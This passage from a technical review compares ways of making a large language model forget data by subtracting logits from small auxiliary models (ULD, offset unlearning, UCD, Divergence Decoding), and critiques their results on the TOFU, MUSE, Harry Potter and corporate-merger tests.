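In one successful sample answer, the corrected model says fluently that Hina Ameen, an invented author who writes about geology, works "primarily in the genre of mythology". The model stays fluent when the correction is applied at the strength used in training, but much higher strengths produce gibberish.

The small model had 7 billion weights, more than half as many as its target. The combined system has to run 27 billion weights for each token, about twice as many as the target alone. Because the small model was so large, the experiment gives little evidence about whether a model a tenth or a hundredth of the target's size could supply the correction. The final version of the paper, from 2025, adds a test of smaller models on a Qwen target with 7 billion weights. With a small model of 0.5 billion weights, utility stayed above that of direct fine-tuning, but forget quality fell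 much further below the retrained model's.

### ULD reverses the training objective

Ji and colleagues trace the trouble with unlearning to the difference in size between what a model should forget and what it should keep. The forget set might be one novel, while the rest is everything else the model knows, and no retain set can cover that. Their small model, which they call the assistant, therefore learns the opposite of what unlearning requires. It learns to predict the forget set and to have no opinion about anything else. The correction is a plain subtraction:

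corrected logits = logits of P − α · logits of the assistant

Suppose the forget set is a biography of Isaac Newton. For the prompt "Isaac Newton was a famous", both models give "physicist" a high logit, and the subtraction lowers P's logit for that word. For the same prompt about Aristotle, the assistant should give every token the same logit. The subtraction then lowers all of P's logits equally, which cancels in the softmax fraction, so P's answer doesn't change. In practice, the assistant's logits are only approximately equal, so P's answers can still change a little.

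ULD is a special case of the offset formula in which p is the assistant and q is a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. ULD needs only one small model because a uniform distribution doesn't require one. But a uniform distribution is a poor substitute for a model that wasn't trained on the forget set, since such a model would still predict ordinary English. In the sentence "Hina Ameen primarily contributes to the geology genre", it would give "the" about as high a probability after "to" as p does, so the ratio between q and p at that word would be close to 1. In ULD, an assistant that has learned the whole sentence also gives "the" a high probability, so subtracting its logits makes an ordinary word less likely.

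Ji and colleagues use a filter from contrastive decoding to limit errors from the subtraction. The filter removes tokens that have a far lower probability under the large model than its top token. Without it, an absurd token could be selected because its probability is even lower under the small model.

### Why the assistant's loss has a floor

The assistant's loss has two parts:

loss = L(forget set) + w · L(retain set, uniform)

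The first part is the ordinary training loss on the forget set. The second measures how far the assistant's output on the retain set is from uniform. Ji and colleagues set the weight w to 6.5. The first part cannot fall below zero, which it approaches as the assistant becomes certain of every correct token. The second part cannot fall below the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.4 for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, which it reaches when the output is uniform. The total therefore has a lower bound, whereas the loss in gradient ascent can fall without limit.

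In ULD, if the assistant gives the correct token a probability of a, the loss gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − a, so it shrinks as the assistant learns. In gradient ascent, the gradient grows as the model forgets. In Ji and colleagues' plots, the corrected model's loss on the forget set rose steadily and then levelled off under ULD, but quickly diverged with gradient ascent and a KL penalty.

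Over-unlearning can still happen even though the assistant's loss has a lower bound. When the assistant's probability for a correct token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its loss on that token falls by only about 0.1, but the odds rise from 9 to 99. At the subtraction strength of 0.75 that Ji and colleagues used on TOFU, this lowers the token's corrected odds by a further factor of six. The operator has to choose how long to train the assistant and how strongly to subtract.

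Training the target model directly can give poor results even when the loss is bounded. Ji and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the target towards a uniform distribution on the forget set. Even with a KL penalty on the retain set, forget quality was 3 × 10⁻²⁴ and ROUGE on the forget set fell to 2.7, because the training destroyed ordinary language along with the facts. ULD does not require moving the large model's weights towards an unknown distribution.

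### An assistant made from the target's own layers

The subtraction requires an assistant with the same vocabulary as the target, and not every family of models includes a suitable small one. Ji and colleagues solved this by building the assistant from part of the target. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers and then through an output head that turns the final result into logits. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the assistant consists of the first 8 layers with the output head attached to the eighth. Ji and colleagues report that it has 1.1 to 1.3 billion weights.

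They kept these weights fixed and trained LoRA additions with fewer than 20 million weights. LoRA stores each addition as the product of two thin matrices. They used a rank of 32, so the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 262,000 weights, while the matrix itself has about 17 million. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, took less than a third as long as with NPO, the most efficient competitor with comparable forgetting.

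Building ULD's assistant requires the target model's weights, while offset unlearning needs only the target's logits and a small model with the same vocabulary. Anyone with the weights could also fine-tune the target directly, so the case for ULD depends on using less compute for training, doing less damage and leaving the base model unchanged.

The assistant also has a privacy drawback. Huang and colleagues criticize methods that put the unwanted data in the prompt because the operator has to keep a list of it. With ULD, the operator has to keep a model whose purpose is to recite the forget set, and anyone who obtained that model would have the material in concentrated form. In offset unlearning, q has learned to avoid the answers, although comparing q with p could still show which tokens training had suppressed.

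### ULD's results on invented authors

Ji and colleagues corrected a Llama 2 7B model that had learned all 200 of TOFU's authors, with these results:

| Authors to forget | Forget quality | ROUGE on forget set (retrained model) | Model utility | ROUGE on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 40.7 (37.6) | 0.62 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 41.2 (39.3) | 0.62 | 93.4 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 42.6 (39.8) | 0.62 | 85.9 |

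Before unlearning, the model's utility was 0.62 and its ROUGE on the retain set was 98.2. With 20 authors to forget, NPO with a retain loss had the best forget quality among ULD's competitors, at 0.29, but its utility fell to 0.53 and its ROUGE on the retain set fell to 41.1. ULD did much better on all three measures, and the test detected no difference between its truth ratios and the retrained model's.

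The claim that ULD "loses 0% of model utility" needs qualifying. The last column shows that ROUGE on the retain set fell by 12 points with 20 authors to forget, and the loss grew with the size of the forget set. This loss barely affects utility, which is a harmonic mean of nine scores, because most of the other eight are much lower and dominate the mean. If ROUGE on the retain set falls from 98.2 to 85.9 and nothing else changes, utility goes from 0.620 to 0.614. A user who asks about an author the model was supposed to keep would notice the difference more easily than someone reading the utility score.

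The forget-quality values are also less precise than they appear. Ji and colleagues give 0.48 in the main table of their preprint and 0.52 in the main table of the final version, which still gives 0.48 in another table. They ran too few experiments to give error bars, and they attribute the difference between their NPO scores and published ones to sensitivity to random seeds. For every method, they reported results from the epoch with the highest forget quality. Choosing that epoch requires the retrained model, which someone unlearning data from a commercial model would not have. Huang and colleagues' procedure also requires the retrained model, because it uses that model's ROUGE to set the learning rate.

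The sample answers suggest that after the subtraction, the model often guesses fluently. When asked for memorable books by the fictional author Takashi Nakamura, the original model lists titles it learned, such as *The Breath Between Waves*. The retrained model makes up other titles, as does the ULD model, which gives *Kaleidoscope City* and *Radiant Railways*. The model trained with gradient ascent repeats the word "work".

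The results are less reassuring in an example where Newton is the subject to forget. After ten epochs of gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the model only repeated "Christmas", from Newton's birth date, even when the question was about Aristotle. The ULD model still gave correct birth details for Aristotle and for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who was not in the retain set. But it described Newton as a fictional character, and a model trained without any text about Newton would have no basis for that answer.

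### The rewritten training data

Much of ULD's success depends on extra training data. Ji and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two paraphrases of every question and answer in the forget set, along with two wrong answers to each question. They added the paraphrases to the material that the assistant should remember, and the wrong answers to the material on which it should stay flat. With 20 authors to forget, the assistant had 1,200 examples to remember, made up of 400 original questions and 800 paraphrases. It had to stay flat on the 800 wrong answers and on 400 questions about authors to keep.

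They then removed each kind of extra data in turn:

| Paraphrases | Wrong answers | Forget quality | ROUGE on forget set | Model utility | ROUGE on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.7 | 0.53 | 34.1 |
| No | Yes | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 43.8 | 0.63 | 84.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.51 | 12.7 | 0.55 | 72.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 42.4 | 0.62 | 86.4 |

Without either kind, the method loses most of its advantage. Its utility equals that of the best NPO variant and its forget quality is far lower, so the reversed objective is not enough by itself.

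Forget quality depends on training the assistant on paraphrases. An assistant that has seen only one wording of an answer can learn that wording without responding to others. The target model then still prefers a paraphrase of the correct answer to the false answers, and the truth ratio detects this remaining knowledge because it uses such a paraphrase.

Wrong answers mainly prevent damage. Ji and colleagues explain that they limit what the assistant learns, since without them it may give the memorized answer to any question of a similar form. They have just as large an effect on the forget set, where ROUGE with paraphrases alone fell to 12.7, far below the retrained model's 39.8, which is over-unlearning. The assistant had probably become too confident about the ordinary words in the answers, which wrong answers in the same wording would counteract.

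The two middle rows also show that relying on one measure can be misleading. With wrong answers alone, ROUGE on the forget set is close to the retrained model's, but forget quality is close to zero. With paraphrases alone, forget quality is excellent, but the model's written answers lose most of their overlap with the reference.

The competing methods did not originally have the extra data, which could make the comparison unfair. Ji and colleagues gave it to them, and it made most of them worse. For NPO with a KL penalty, forget quality fell from 0.07 to 10⁻⁴ and utility from 0.32 to 0.08. This suggests that the data alone does not explain ULD's lead. The comparison still favours ULD somewhat, because three times as much data means three times as many updates per epoch, and more updates at the same learning rate can do more harm to methods whose losses have no lower bound.

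By contrast, the ordinary retain set could be left out. When Ji and colleagues removed all the questions about authors to keep and left only the wrong answers, utility was 0.61 and forget quality 0.22. This supports their argument that an assistant does not need training examples covering everything it should not learn. However, they measured the effect by utility, which changes little when performance on the remaining invented authors drops.

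### ULD on Harry Potter

To test on real text, Ji and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for one epoch on 400 passages from the Harry Potter books, each 512 tokens long. They then tried to remove the passages, using ordinary web text as the retain set. They measured forgetting by giving the model the first 200 tokens of a passage and comparing its continuation with the book by ROUGE and by BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words. They measured retained ability by average accuracy on six standard benchmarks and by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

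| Model | BLEU | ROUGE | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the passages | 0.74 | 8.97 | 9.80 | 67.24 |
| Target model | 8.02 | 16.98 | 9.81 | 66.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 48.13 | 35.59 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.82 | 5.76 | 14.85 | 61.77 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 6.84 | 15.44 | 61.14 |
| ULD | 0.67 | 4.58 | 9.95 | 66.85 |

ULD barely affected general ability, while the NPO variants lost more than 5 points of accuracy. Ji and colleagues take the low overlap with the books as a sign of effective unlearning. But that overlap, measured by ROUGE, was about half what it had been before the model was trained on the passages, so ULD over-unlearned if the earlier model is the standard. That standard is imperfect, since Mistral's original training data may have included the books.

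Ji and colleagues also measured only continuations, so their result does not show whether the model could still answer questions about the story, such as who Harry's friends were. The model in the MUSE experiment could still answer such questions after logit subtraction. The benchmarks for retained ability also cover material unlike the forget set, so they would miss damage to the model's knowledge of other fantasy novels. The tests on invented authors revealed this kind of loss.

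### How the two methods compare

ULD's published results are much better than offset unlearning's. With 10 authors to forget, ULD kept a ROUGE of 93.4 on the remaining invented authors, while offset unlearning kept between 41 and 72. ULD's forget quality was 0.73, while the best offset result was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. But the target models differed in size, and ULD had the rewritten data. Offset unlearning also performed much worse than ULD when Ji and colleagues re-ran it.

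The gap probably comes more from the training objectives than from using one small model or two. Huang and colleagues combined their offset with gradient ascent and other early objectives that also damage models when used to fine-tune them directly. Their framework accepts any objective, so a better one might narrow the gap. Its lasting advantage is that it works without the target's weights, which Ji and colleagues' assistant needs.

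### Later variants

ULD remained a common baseline after 2024. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) includes it as a strong example of unlearning without fine-tuning the target. Later methods changed the design. Suriyakumar and colleagues and Merchant and Levy use ordinary training for two small models, so that a real q replaces the uniform distribution. *CBD* (2026) uses small models to recognize questions about the forget set and keep them from the target, without changing the target's logits.

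*Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a separate language model for the correction takes a lot of compute and offers no guarantees. It replaces the assistant with a small classifier that takes the target's internal state as input. For each possible next token, the classifier estimates f, the probability that the text so far followed by that token comes from the retain data. By Bayes' rule, multiplying P by a perfect f gives Q exactly, provided that P has learned the distribution of its training data.

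A real classifier makes mistakes, and they cost most where P is nearly certain. Suppose P gives the unwanted answer 0.98 and a harmless alternative 0.02. If the classifier gives the unwanted answer 0.05 when it should give almost zero, and gives the alternative 1, the unwanted answer still ends up with a probability of 0.71. Block and colleagues therefore flatten P before applying the classifier:

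corrected probability ∝ P^(1/T) · f

With T = 2, the unwanted answer in the example falls to 0.26. The flattening also affects knowledge that should stay: an answer that P puts at 0.98 and the classifier does not flag drops to about 0.88. Block and colleagues prove that this effect is worse when the retained data is more predictable, which suggests that it would harm recall of exact facts such as dates more than open-ended prose. On TOFU, they report better forget quality and utility than existing methods with a fraction of the training. Their classifier needs the target's internal state, so someone who can see only the logits cannot use it, as with ULD's assistant.

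Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, analyze the whole family of logit corrections, including ULD. They measure distance from the retrained model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, averaged over inputs, and find that

D(Q, corrected) = D(Q, P) + Z(α) + α · [D(Q, q) − D(Q, p)]

Z(α) comes from rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and it is zero or negative for every α up to a calculable maximum. Within that range, the correction cannot move the model further from Q on average, as long as q is at least as close to Q as p is.

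In ULD, q is the uniform distribution and p is the assistant. On text unrelated to the forget set, both are flat, so the bracket is close to zero. Where an answer in the forget set states a private fact, the assistant gives high probability to something Q would not predict. The uniform distribution is then closer to Q than the assistant is, and the condition holds. The condition can fail at ordinary words in the same answer, such as "the", because Q and the assistant both give them high probability and the uniform distribution does not. Whether ULD meets the condition overall depends on the balance between these cases. Dine and Furon tested their theory on classifiers and have not yet shown what that balance is in a language model.

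## Training two small models, with and without the unwanted data

Offset unlearning and ULD each train a single small model with a special objective. Two later methods, Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding (UCD) by Suriyakumar and colleagues and Divergence Decoding by Merchant and Levy, instead fine-tune two copies of a small base model in the ordinary way, one (p) on data that includes the forget set and the other (q) on data without it. Neither copy has to forget anything, so neither can collapse as models do under gradient ascent.

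### The recipe

1. Pick a small base model that has not seen the forget set and has the same vocabulary as the target.
2. Fine-tune a copy on the forget set, or on the forget set and the retain set together, to get p.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy on the retain set alone to get q.
4. Try several values of α on test questions and keep the best one.
5. Run p and q beside the target model P and apply the offset formula at every token.

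For the news articles in MUSE, Merchant and Levy started from Sheared-LLaMA, a model with 1.3 billion weights that splits text into the same tokens as the benchmark's models. They trained each copy for ten passes over its data, at a learning rate that roughly halved the loss by the end. For TOFU, they used two Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion weights that the OpenUnlearning project had already trained and published. One was trained on all 200 invented authors, and the other on only the 180 outside the forget set.

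The small models also have to format their answers the way the large model does. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, give the example of a large model that recommends stocks in a numbered list. If the small models predict a ticker symbol after "1." but the large model is about to write a company's name, the difference between q and p at that point may be mostly noise. Merchant and Levy found that small chat models followed instructions less reliably after fine-tuning, so they trained the small models on questions and answers that the large model had written.

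### What each model should read

The training data determines what the offset contains. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that training adds separate amounts to a model's logits: F for the facts in the forget set, R for the facts in the retain set, and S for the style that both sets share, such as TOFU's question-and-answer format. The target model has learned all three and the retrained model lacks only F, so the ideal offset is −F.

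| Training data for p | Training data for q | Offset (q − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | None (the base model as it is) | −F − S |
| Forget set | Retain set | R − F |
| Both sets | Retain set | −F |

Using the base model as q saves a training run, but the offset then also works against the shared style. Training the copies on separate sets cancels the style if both learned it equally well, but it adds R, which pushes the target further towards the retain set than retraining would. Training p on both sets leaves only −F in the offset. Training effects do not add up exactly, but the approximation explains why p's training data matters.

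Merchant and Levy trained p on both sets for TOFU because of the size imbalance described earlier, but they used separate sets for MUSE. Their reasoning implies that the two MUSE sets are close enough in size for separate training, although R remains in the offset there. Suriyakumar and colleagues used separate sets for both benchmarks.

Training p on everything also makes later deletions simpler. When another request arrives, the operator can keep p and only has to train a new q without the additional data.

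### Lowering scores only, or blocking tokens

The ordinary offset raises some tokens and lowers others. Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried a more cautious version, Unlearning via Contrastive Suppression, which lowers scores but never raises them:

log(corrected probability) = log P − α · max(0, log p − log q) + constant

Eldan and Russinovich's subtraction had the same restriction. The software has to use log-probabilities here, because adding a constant to all of p's raw logits would change which differences are above zero.

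Divergence Decoding has a rank form as well as the linear form, which is the offset formula. At each step, the software ranks all tokens by the logit of p minus the logit of q, then blocks the top k by setting their logits in P to minus infinity. It leaves the other logits unchanged.

The ranking formula in Merchant and Levy's 2026 paper has a capital P, which would compare the large model with q. This looks like a misprint. The formula in their 2025 paper has a lower-case p, and its text describes blocking the tokens on which p and q diverge most. Taken literally, the 2026 formula would block any knowledge the large model has and the small clean model lacks, including knowledge that nobody wants to remove.

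The earlier invented example about an author's genre shows how the forms differ. P, p and q have the same probabilities as before, and α is 1.

| | Historical fiction (true) | Romance | Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction (P) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Linear form | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Lowering only | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Rank form, k = 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Retrained model (Q) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

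The lowering-only form leaves the true answer more likely than the linear form does, because it does not raise the alternatives. The rank form removes the true answer altogether, although a model never trained on text about the author would pick it by chance a quarter of the time.

The rank form ignores the size of the difference between p and q. If the small pair's change is half as large as the change that retraining would make in P, the order of the tokens stays the same, so the operator does not need a matching α. But the rank form blocks k tokens in every context, and where the text has nothing to do with the forget set, accidental differences between the small models determine which ones.

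Blocking a token also complicates the privacy tests, because it gives the token zero probability and so an infinite loss. For these tests, Merchant and Levy instead set the blocked tokens' logits to the kth largest of P's original logits. The rank form's privacy scores therefore measure a milder correction, under which the model could still produce a blocked token.

### UCD on news articles

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested UCD on MUSE's news articles, with Llama 2 13B as the target and Llama 2 7B as the base for both auxiliary models. These are averages over three runs, on the same scales as the earlier MUSE table:

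| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 9.6 | 43.9 |
| UCD, lowering only | 27.1 | 39.8 | −80.4 | 46.7 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.0 | 28.8 | 64.6 | 34.3 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | −23.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 |

UCD comes much closer to the retrained model than any direct method does. The lowering-only version does about as well on both sets of questions but leaves more memorized text, and a membership attack can still detect that the articles were in the training data.

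The verbatim score is the strongest evidence in UCD's favour. With α at 0.01, which hardly changes the target, verbatim memorization was 57.0 and knowledge memorization was 44.3. Compared with these scores, retraining lowered verbatim memorization by 36 points but knowledge memorization by only about 6. The question-and-answer test is therefore a limited measure of how well UCD removes knowledge, especially as the retrained model's scores varied by about 2 points between runs. The 2.3-point difference in utility is also small given the spread of about 1.4 points for each model.

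### UCD on invented authors

With the same models on TOFU, UCD passed the statistical test against the retrained model when it had to forget 10 authors. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the result for 20 authors with a question asking for the name of a writer born in Baku on a particular date. The original model answers "Elvin Mammadov". The retrained model and UCD both answer "Leyla Qasimova", the lowering-only version gives another invented name, and the model trained with gradient ascent repeats the word "story". The exact match is striking, but this is one selected example.

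UCD may also have had higher utility than the retrained model because the retrained model did poorly on the authors it was supposed to keep. In the paper's appendix, with 20 authors to forget, the row labelled "baseline", apparently the retrained model, has a ROUGE of only 0.41 on the retained authors. That is almost the same as its 0.40 on the forget set, which it was not trained on. By contrast, the retrained 13B model in Huang and colleagues' experiment scored 95.8 out of 100 on the authors it kept. UCD's own ROUGE on the retained authors was 0.54, with a spread of 0.20 between runs, which is weak evidence that the correction preserves knowledge of them. If the target had learned the authors equally badly, there was also less to remove.

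The same doubt applies to the largest test, in which a pair of 13B models corrected Llama 2 70B. UCD's forgetting was close to the retrained model's, and its utility was about 62 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the retrained model. A retrained 13B model had a utility of 62.9 in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so the retrained model's 45 percent in the 70B test is the surprising number.

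The 70B test gives clearer evidence about the hardware needed for training. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained the two small models on two GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Gradient ascent on the 70B model needed eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes each, and gradient difference and NPO ran out of memory even on those. But generating text with UCD took four of the larger GPUs, compared with one for a directly unlearned model.

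### Divergence Decoding on invented authors

Merchant and Levy used their 1B pair to correct Llama 3.1 8B so that it would forget 20 of TOFU's authors. They scored the results with the OpenUnlearning package, in which a higher memorization score means less knowledge of the forget set. A utility of 1 corresponds to the target model's utility before unlearning.

| Model or method | Aggregate | Memorization (reversed) | Privacy | Utility |
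|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear (α = 1.5) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank (k = 20) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gradient difference | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| SimNPO | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
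| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Offset unlearning | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The linear form matches the retrained model's aggregate and comes within 0.03 of it on each component. This is better evidence than a high aggregate alone, since two systems can have the same aggregate but different component scores. The rank form's higher aggregate is a sign of over-unlearning, so its 0.85 is worse than the linear form's 0.78 when the goal is to reproduce Q.

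The comparison was fair to the direct methods, because Merchant and Levy searched eight learning rates and up to ten passes over the data for each one. Gradient difference did far better in their study than in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, but the retrained model's aggregate score was also higher, so aggregate scores should be compared only within a study.

The low scores for ULD and offset unlearning are less informative. With ULD, the target model lost more than half of its utility in this test but almost none in Ji and colleagues' own experiments, where the rewritten training data made a large difference. The re-run may have left out something the method depends on.

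The experiment was also a best case for the small pair, because the 1B models had learned the same authors from the same questions as the 8B target and the 8B retrained model. The pair was in effect a small copy of P and Q, so the difference between its two models was more likely to resemble the change needed in the large model. Someone correcting a commercial model would rarely know its training data and procedure well enough to copy them.

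### The weaker result on memorized text

On MUSE's news articles, Divergence Decoding did slightly better than its strongest competitors at removing knowledge, but worse at stopping the model from reproducing passages word for word. Merchant and Levy attribute the difference to the complexity of the tasks. Simple filters or classifiers can recognize a passage copied from the training text, but a question phrased in new words requires a system that understands it, and the small models can provide some of that understanding.

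The best setting also differed by task. With the 1.3B pair, blocking 100 tokens came closest to the retrained model on memorized passages, while the linear form with α at 0.8 came closest on questions. Blocking the next word once is enough to interrupt a recitation. The linear form has to lower that word's score enough to overcome P's near certainty, which probably explains why it did worse on the passages. An operator who wants to remove both the wording and the facts has to compromise between these settings.

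UCD's verbatim score was within half a point of the retrained model's, which shows that the linear form can match retraining on memorized passages. But its auxiliary models were more than half the size of the target. A small pair may also fail where the target is nearly certain, as it is when it reproduces a memorized passage. Block and colleagues found this weakness in classifiers trained on limited data.

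### The need for a small model that never saw the data

Both methods assume that q has not learned the forget set, so the base model must not have learned it either. For this reason, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only the news half of MUSE. The news articles appeared after Llama 2's training data ended, so no Llama 2 base model had learned them. The researchers had no base model that hadn't learned the Harry Potter books, and they say that getting one would have meant training a Llama 2 model from scratch.

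If the base model already knows the forget set, the offset is still nonzero, because further training on the forget set makes p more confident than q. Eldan and Russinovich relied on this effect. But the offset then depends on how much the further training changed p, which differs from fact to fact.

For example, suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.20 to a fact that was not in its training data, and training raises this to 0.60 in p. The odds rise sixfold, so at α = 1 the correction divides P's odds on that fact by six. If the base model already assigns 0.98 to another fact, training might raise this to 0.99. The odds then only roughly double, and if P assigned that fact 0.98, the correction lowers it only to 0.96. The correction is therefore weakest for facts that the small base model already rates as very likely, and the large model probably rates the same facts as very likely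 too. A larger α would strengthen the correction for these facts, but it would over-correct everything else.

For text that has circulated widely on the web for years, a public small model is unlikely to be clean. The condition is easier to meet in a few situations:

- A company has fine-tuned a large model on private documents. A small public model has never seen them, and the company holds the complete set.
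- The unwanted text is newer than the small model's training data. As the developers of small models add newer data, this becomes less common, and an older model may not share the target's vocabulary.
- The unwanted facts are obscure enough that a small model never learned them, even if they were in its training data.

Otherwise, someone has to train a small model from scratch on filtered data. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. On the same text, a 1B model would therefore take about a seventieth as much computation as a 70B one, but a 13B model, the size UCD used for its 70B target, would take nearly a fifth as much. The developer of the large model could train the small one because it has the original data, but an outside customer usually could not. The filter also has to catch every copy and paraphrase of the unwanted text,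 including plot summaries, reviews and fan discussions in the case of a novel, because whatever it misses goes into q.

### Replacing the clean model with an unlearned one

Fine-tuning a model directly to unlearn the forget set takes less compute than training a clean model, and the result can be used as a substitute. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this by replacing the clean model with the one produced by the best direct method, which was NPO with a retain loss for the news articles.

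| System | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| NPO with retain loss, alone | 1.0 | 28.8 | 64.6 | 34.3 |
| With UCD | 1.4 | 25.5 | 63.9 | 28.1 |
| With UCD, lowering only | 3.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 | 39.3 |

In these results, ordinary UCD cut utility by 6 points and moved knowledge memorization further from the retrained model's, which does not support their report that adding UCD improves the trade-off between forgetting and utility. The lowering-only version brought all four scores closer to the retrained model's. They suggest that when the clean model is only an approximation, the difference between the models gives useful information about the forget set but poor information about the retain set, so using it to raise scores does more harm than good.

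On TOFU, Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the substitution improved on the direct method in both tests. But it made no meaningful difference when the substitute came from gradient ascent or gradient difference, both of which had already damaged the model. So when no clean model exists, the small-model method depends on a good unlearning method. Even with the lowering-only version, privacy leakage on the news articles stayed near 60, far from the 9.6 reached with a clean q.

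### A test on knowledge from the original training

TOFU and MUSE add the unwanted material to a finished model by fine-tuning. Merchant and Levy also tried to remove facts that a model had learned in its original training. They wanted to test financial predictions on past events, which is misleading if the model retains information about what happened. They used a pair of 4B models to guide removal from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from the same family.

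They started with 294 large corporate mergers completed by American companies since 2010 and asked both sizes of Gemma four times what each buyer had acquired in the relevant year. They kept the 41 mergers that appeared in at least three of the 27B model's answers and at most one of the 4B model's. They explain that fine-tuning changes the small model's output less if it already contains knowledge of the merger, so this selection removed the cases that would have lacked a clean small model.

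The researchers divided the 41 mergers into two groups and used each in turn as the forget set, with the other as the retain set. They trained the small models on the 27B model's answers to eight kinds of question about the mergers, such as why the buyer wanted the company. They then asked the corrected 27B model to imagine it was the end of the previous year and name two or three companies the buyer might consider buying. Both forms of Divergence Decoding significantly reduced how often it named the real target of a merger in the forget set.

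The correction did little damage to general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 27B model scored 77.9 before the correction and 77.6 with the linear form at α = 2. The rank form, which blocked 250 tokens at each step, lowered the score to 75.1.

This experiment shows that a small model can learn a fact by fine-tuning and help suppress it in a large model that learned it in another way. But because there was no retrained 27B model to compare with, it does not show that the large model then behaves as if it had never learned the fact. A well-informed analyst without hindsight would have guessed some of the mergers. If the corrected model named them less often than such an analyst, it would be too pessimistic about those deals and would bias the financial test in the opposite direction.

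### How far the benchmarks represent real requests

Benchmarks about invented authors guarantee that the clean small model has never seen the unwanted data, and benchmarks built from recent news almost guarantee it. Results on these benchmarks therefore show how well an offset transfers when q is correct, but they don't show whether anyone could obtain such a q for the data in a real request.

The benchmarks also make p's task easier. In TOFU, the large and small models learn each fact from the same few sentences, shortly before the test. In its original training, P may have learned a fact from thousands of documents, in several languages and in connection with other facts. A p trained on a short list of questions learns the fact in fewer contexts, so the correction can miss others, as with the earlier passport question. The merger experiment tested one such change of context, from questions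 about a completed deal to a request for a prediction, but both concerned the same buyer and year.

The benchmarks supply the complete forget set. A person can point to the records she wants a company to erase, and a publisher can list its articles. But someone who wants to remove knowledge of how to make a biological weapon has no such list, because the relevant facts are spread across textbooks and papers that also contain much worth keeping. In the merger experiment, the large model generated its own forget set by answering questions about each deal, but this only covers facts the operator already knows to ask about.

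## Choosing the small model's size and family, and the strength of the correction

Anyone who trains a small pair has to choose the two models' size and family, and the correction strength, α, which sets how strongly their offset is applied. The best α changes with size and family. The most complete measurements come from Divergence Decoding, for which Merchant and Levy varied all three settings on TOFU's invented authors and MUSE's news articles.

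### How large the small models need to be

On TOFU, tripling the size of the small models made almost no difference. With the best α for each pair, the linear form had an aggregate score of 0.78 ± 0.01 with 1B models and 0.79 ± 0.02 with 3B models. The rank form scored 0.85 with both. The retrained model, which is the target, scored 0.78, so the linear form's match with the 1B pair left no room for a larger pair to get closer on this measure.

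The larger pair helped when α was too low. At α = 1, the aggregate was 0.70 with 3B models and 0.59 with 1B models. On TOFU, a small pair with a higher α can therefore provide much of the benefit of a larger pair.

Size mattered more on MUSE than on TOFU. On MUSE, Merchant and Levy measured the straight-line distance between the corrected model's scores and the retrained model's, as a percentage of the uncorrected target's distance. Going from 1.3B to 2.7B models reduced this distance noticeably more than going from 1B to 3B did on TOFU. But in Merchant and Levy's 2025 paper on financial prediction, smaller models did better at stopping the target from reciting news articles, while larger models did better on questions about those articles.

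The smallest models in these tests were trigram models, tables of word counts built with a 2007 method called Stupid Backoff. If a three-token sequence never occurred in the training text, the method uses a shorter one and lowers the score. The software computes the scores in advance, so the tables add almost no computation when the target model generates text.

Two tokens of context are often enough to recognize a memorized passage. If the forget set contains a three-token sequence that the retain set does not, the difference between the two trigram tables points to the token that continues the passage. For memorized news passages, the best trigram setting blocked only one token at each step.

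The two preceding words are not enough to answer most questions about a person. In TOFU's sentence "Hina Ameen primarily contributes to the geology genre", the two words before the genre are "to the". Those words also appear in sentences about other authors, so the table doesn't link Hina Ameen to geology. If the target model words its answer differently, the two preceding words change and the table may have no useful count. This explains why the trigram models failed on TOFU.

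The small models therefore need to be capable when the answer depends on something said much earlier, or when users may ask for the same fact in different words. Word counts may be enough for a publisher that only wants a model to stop reproducing its articles, and Merchant and Levy propose the trigram version for this purpose.

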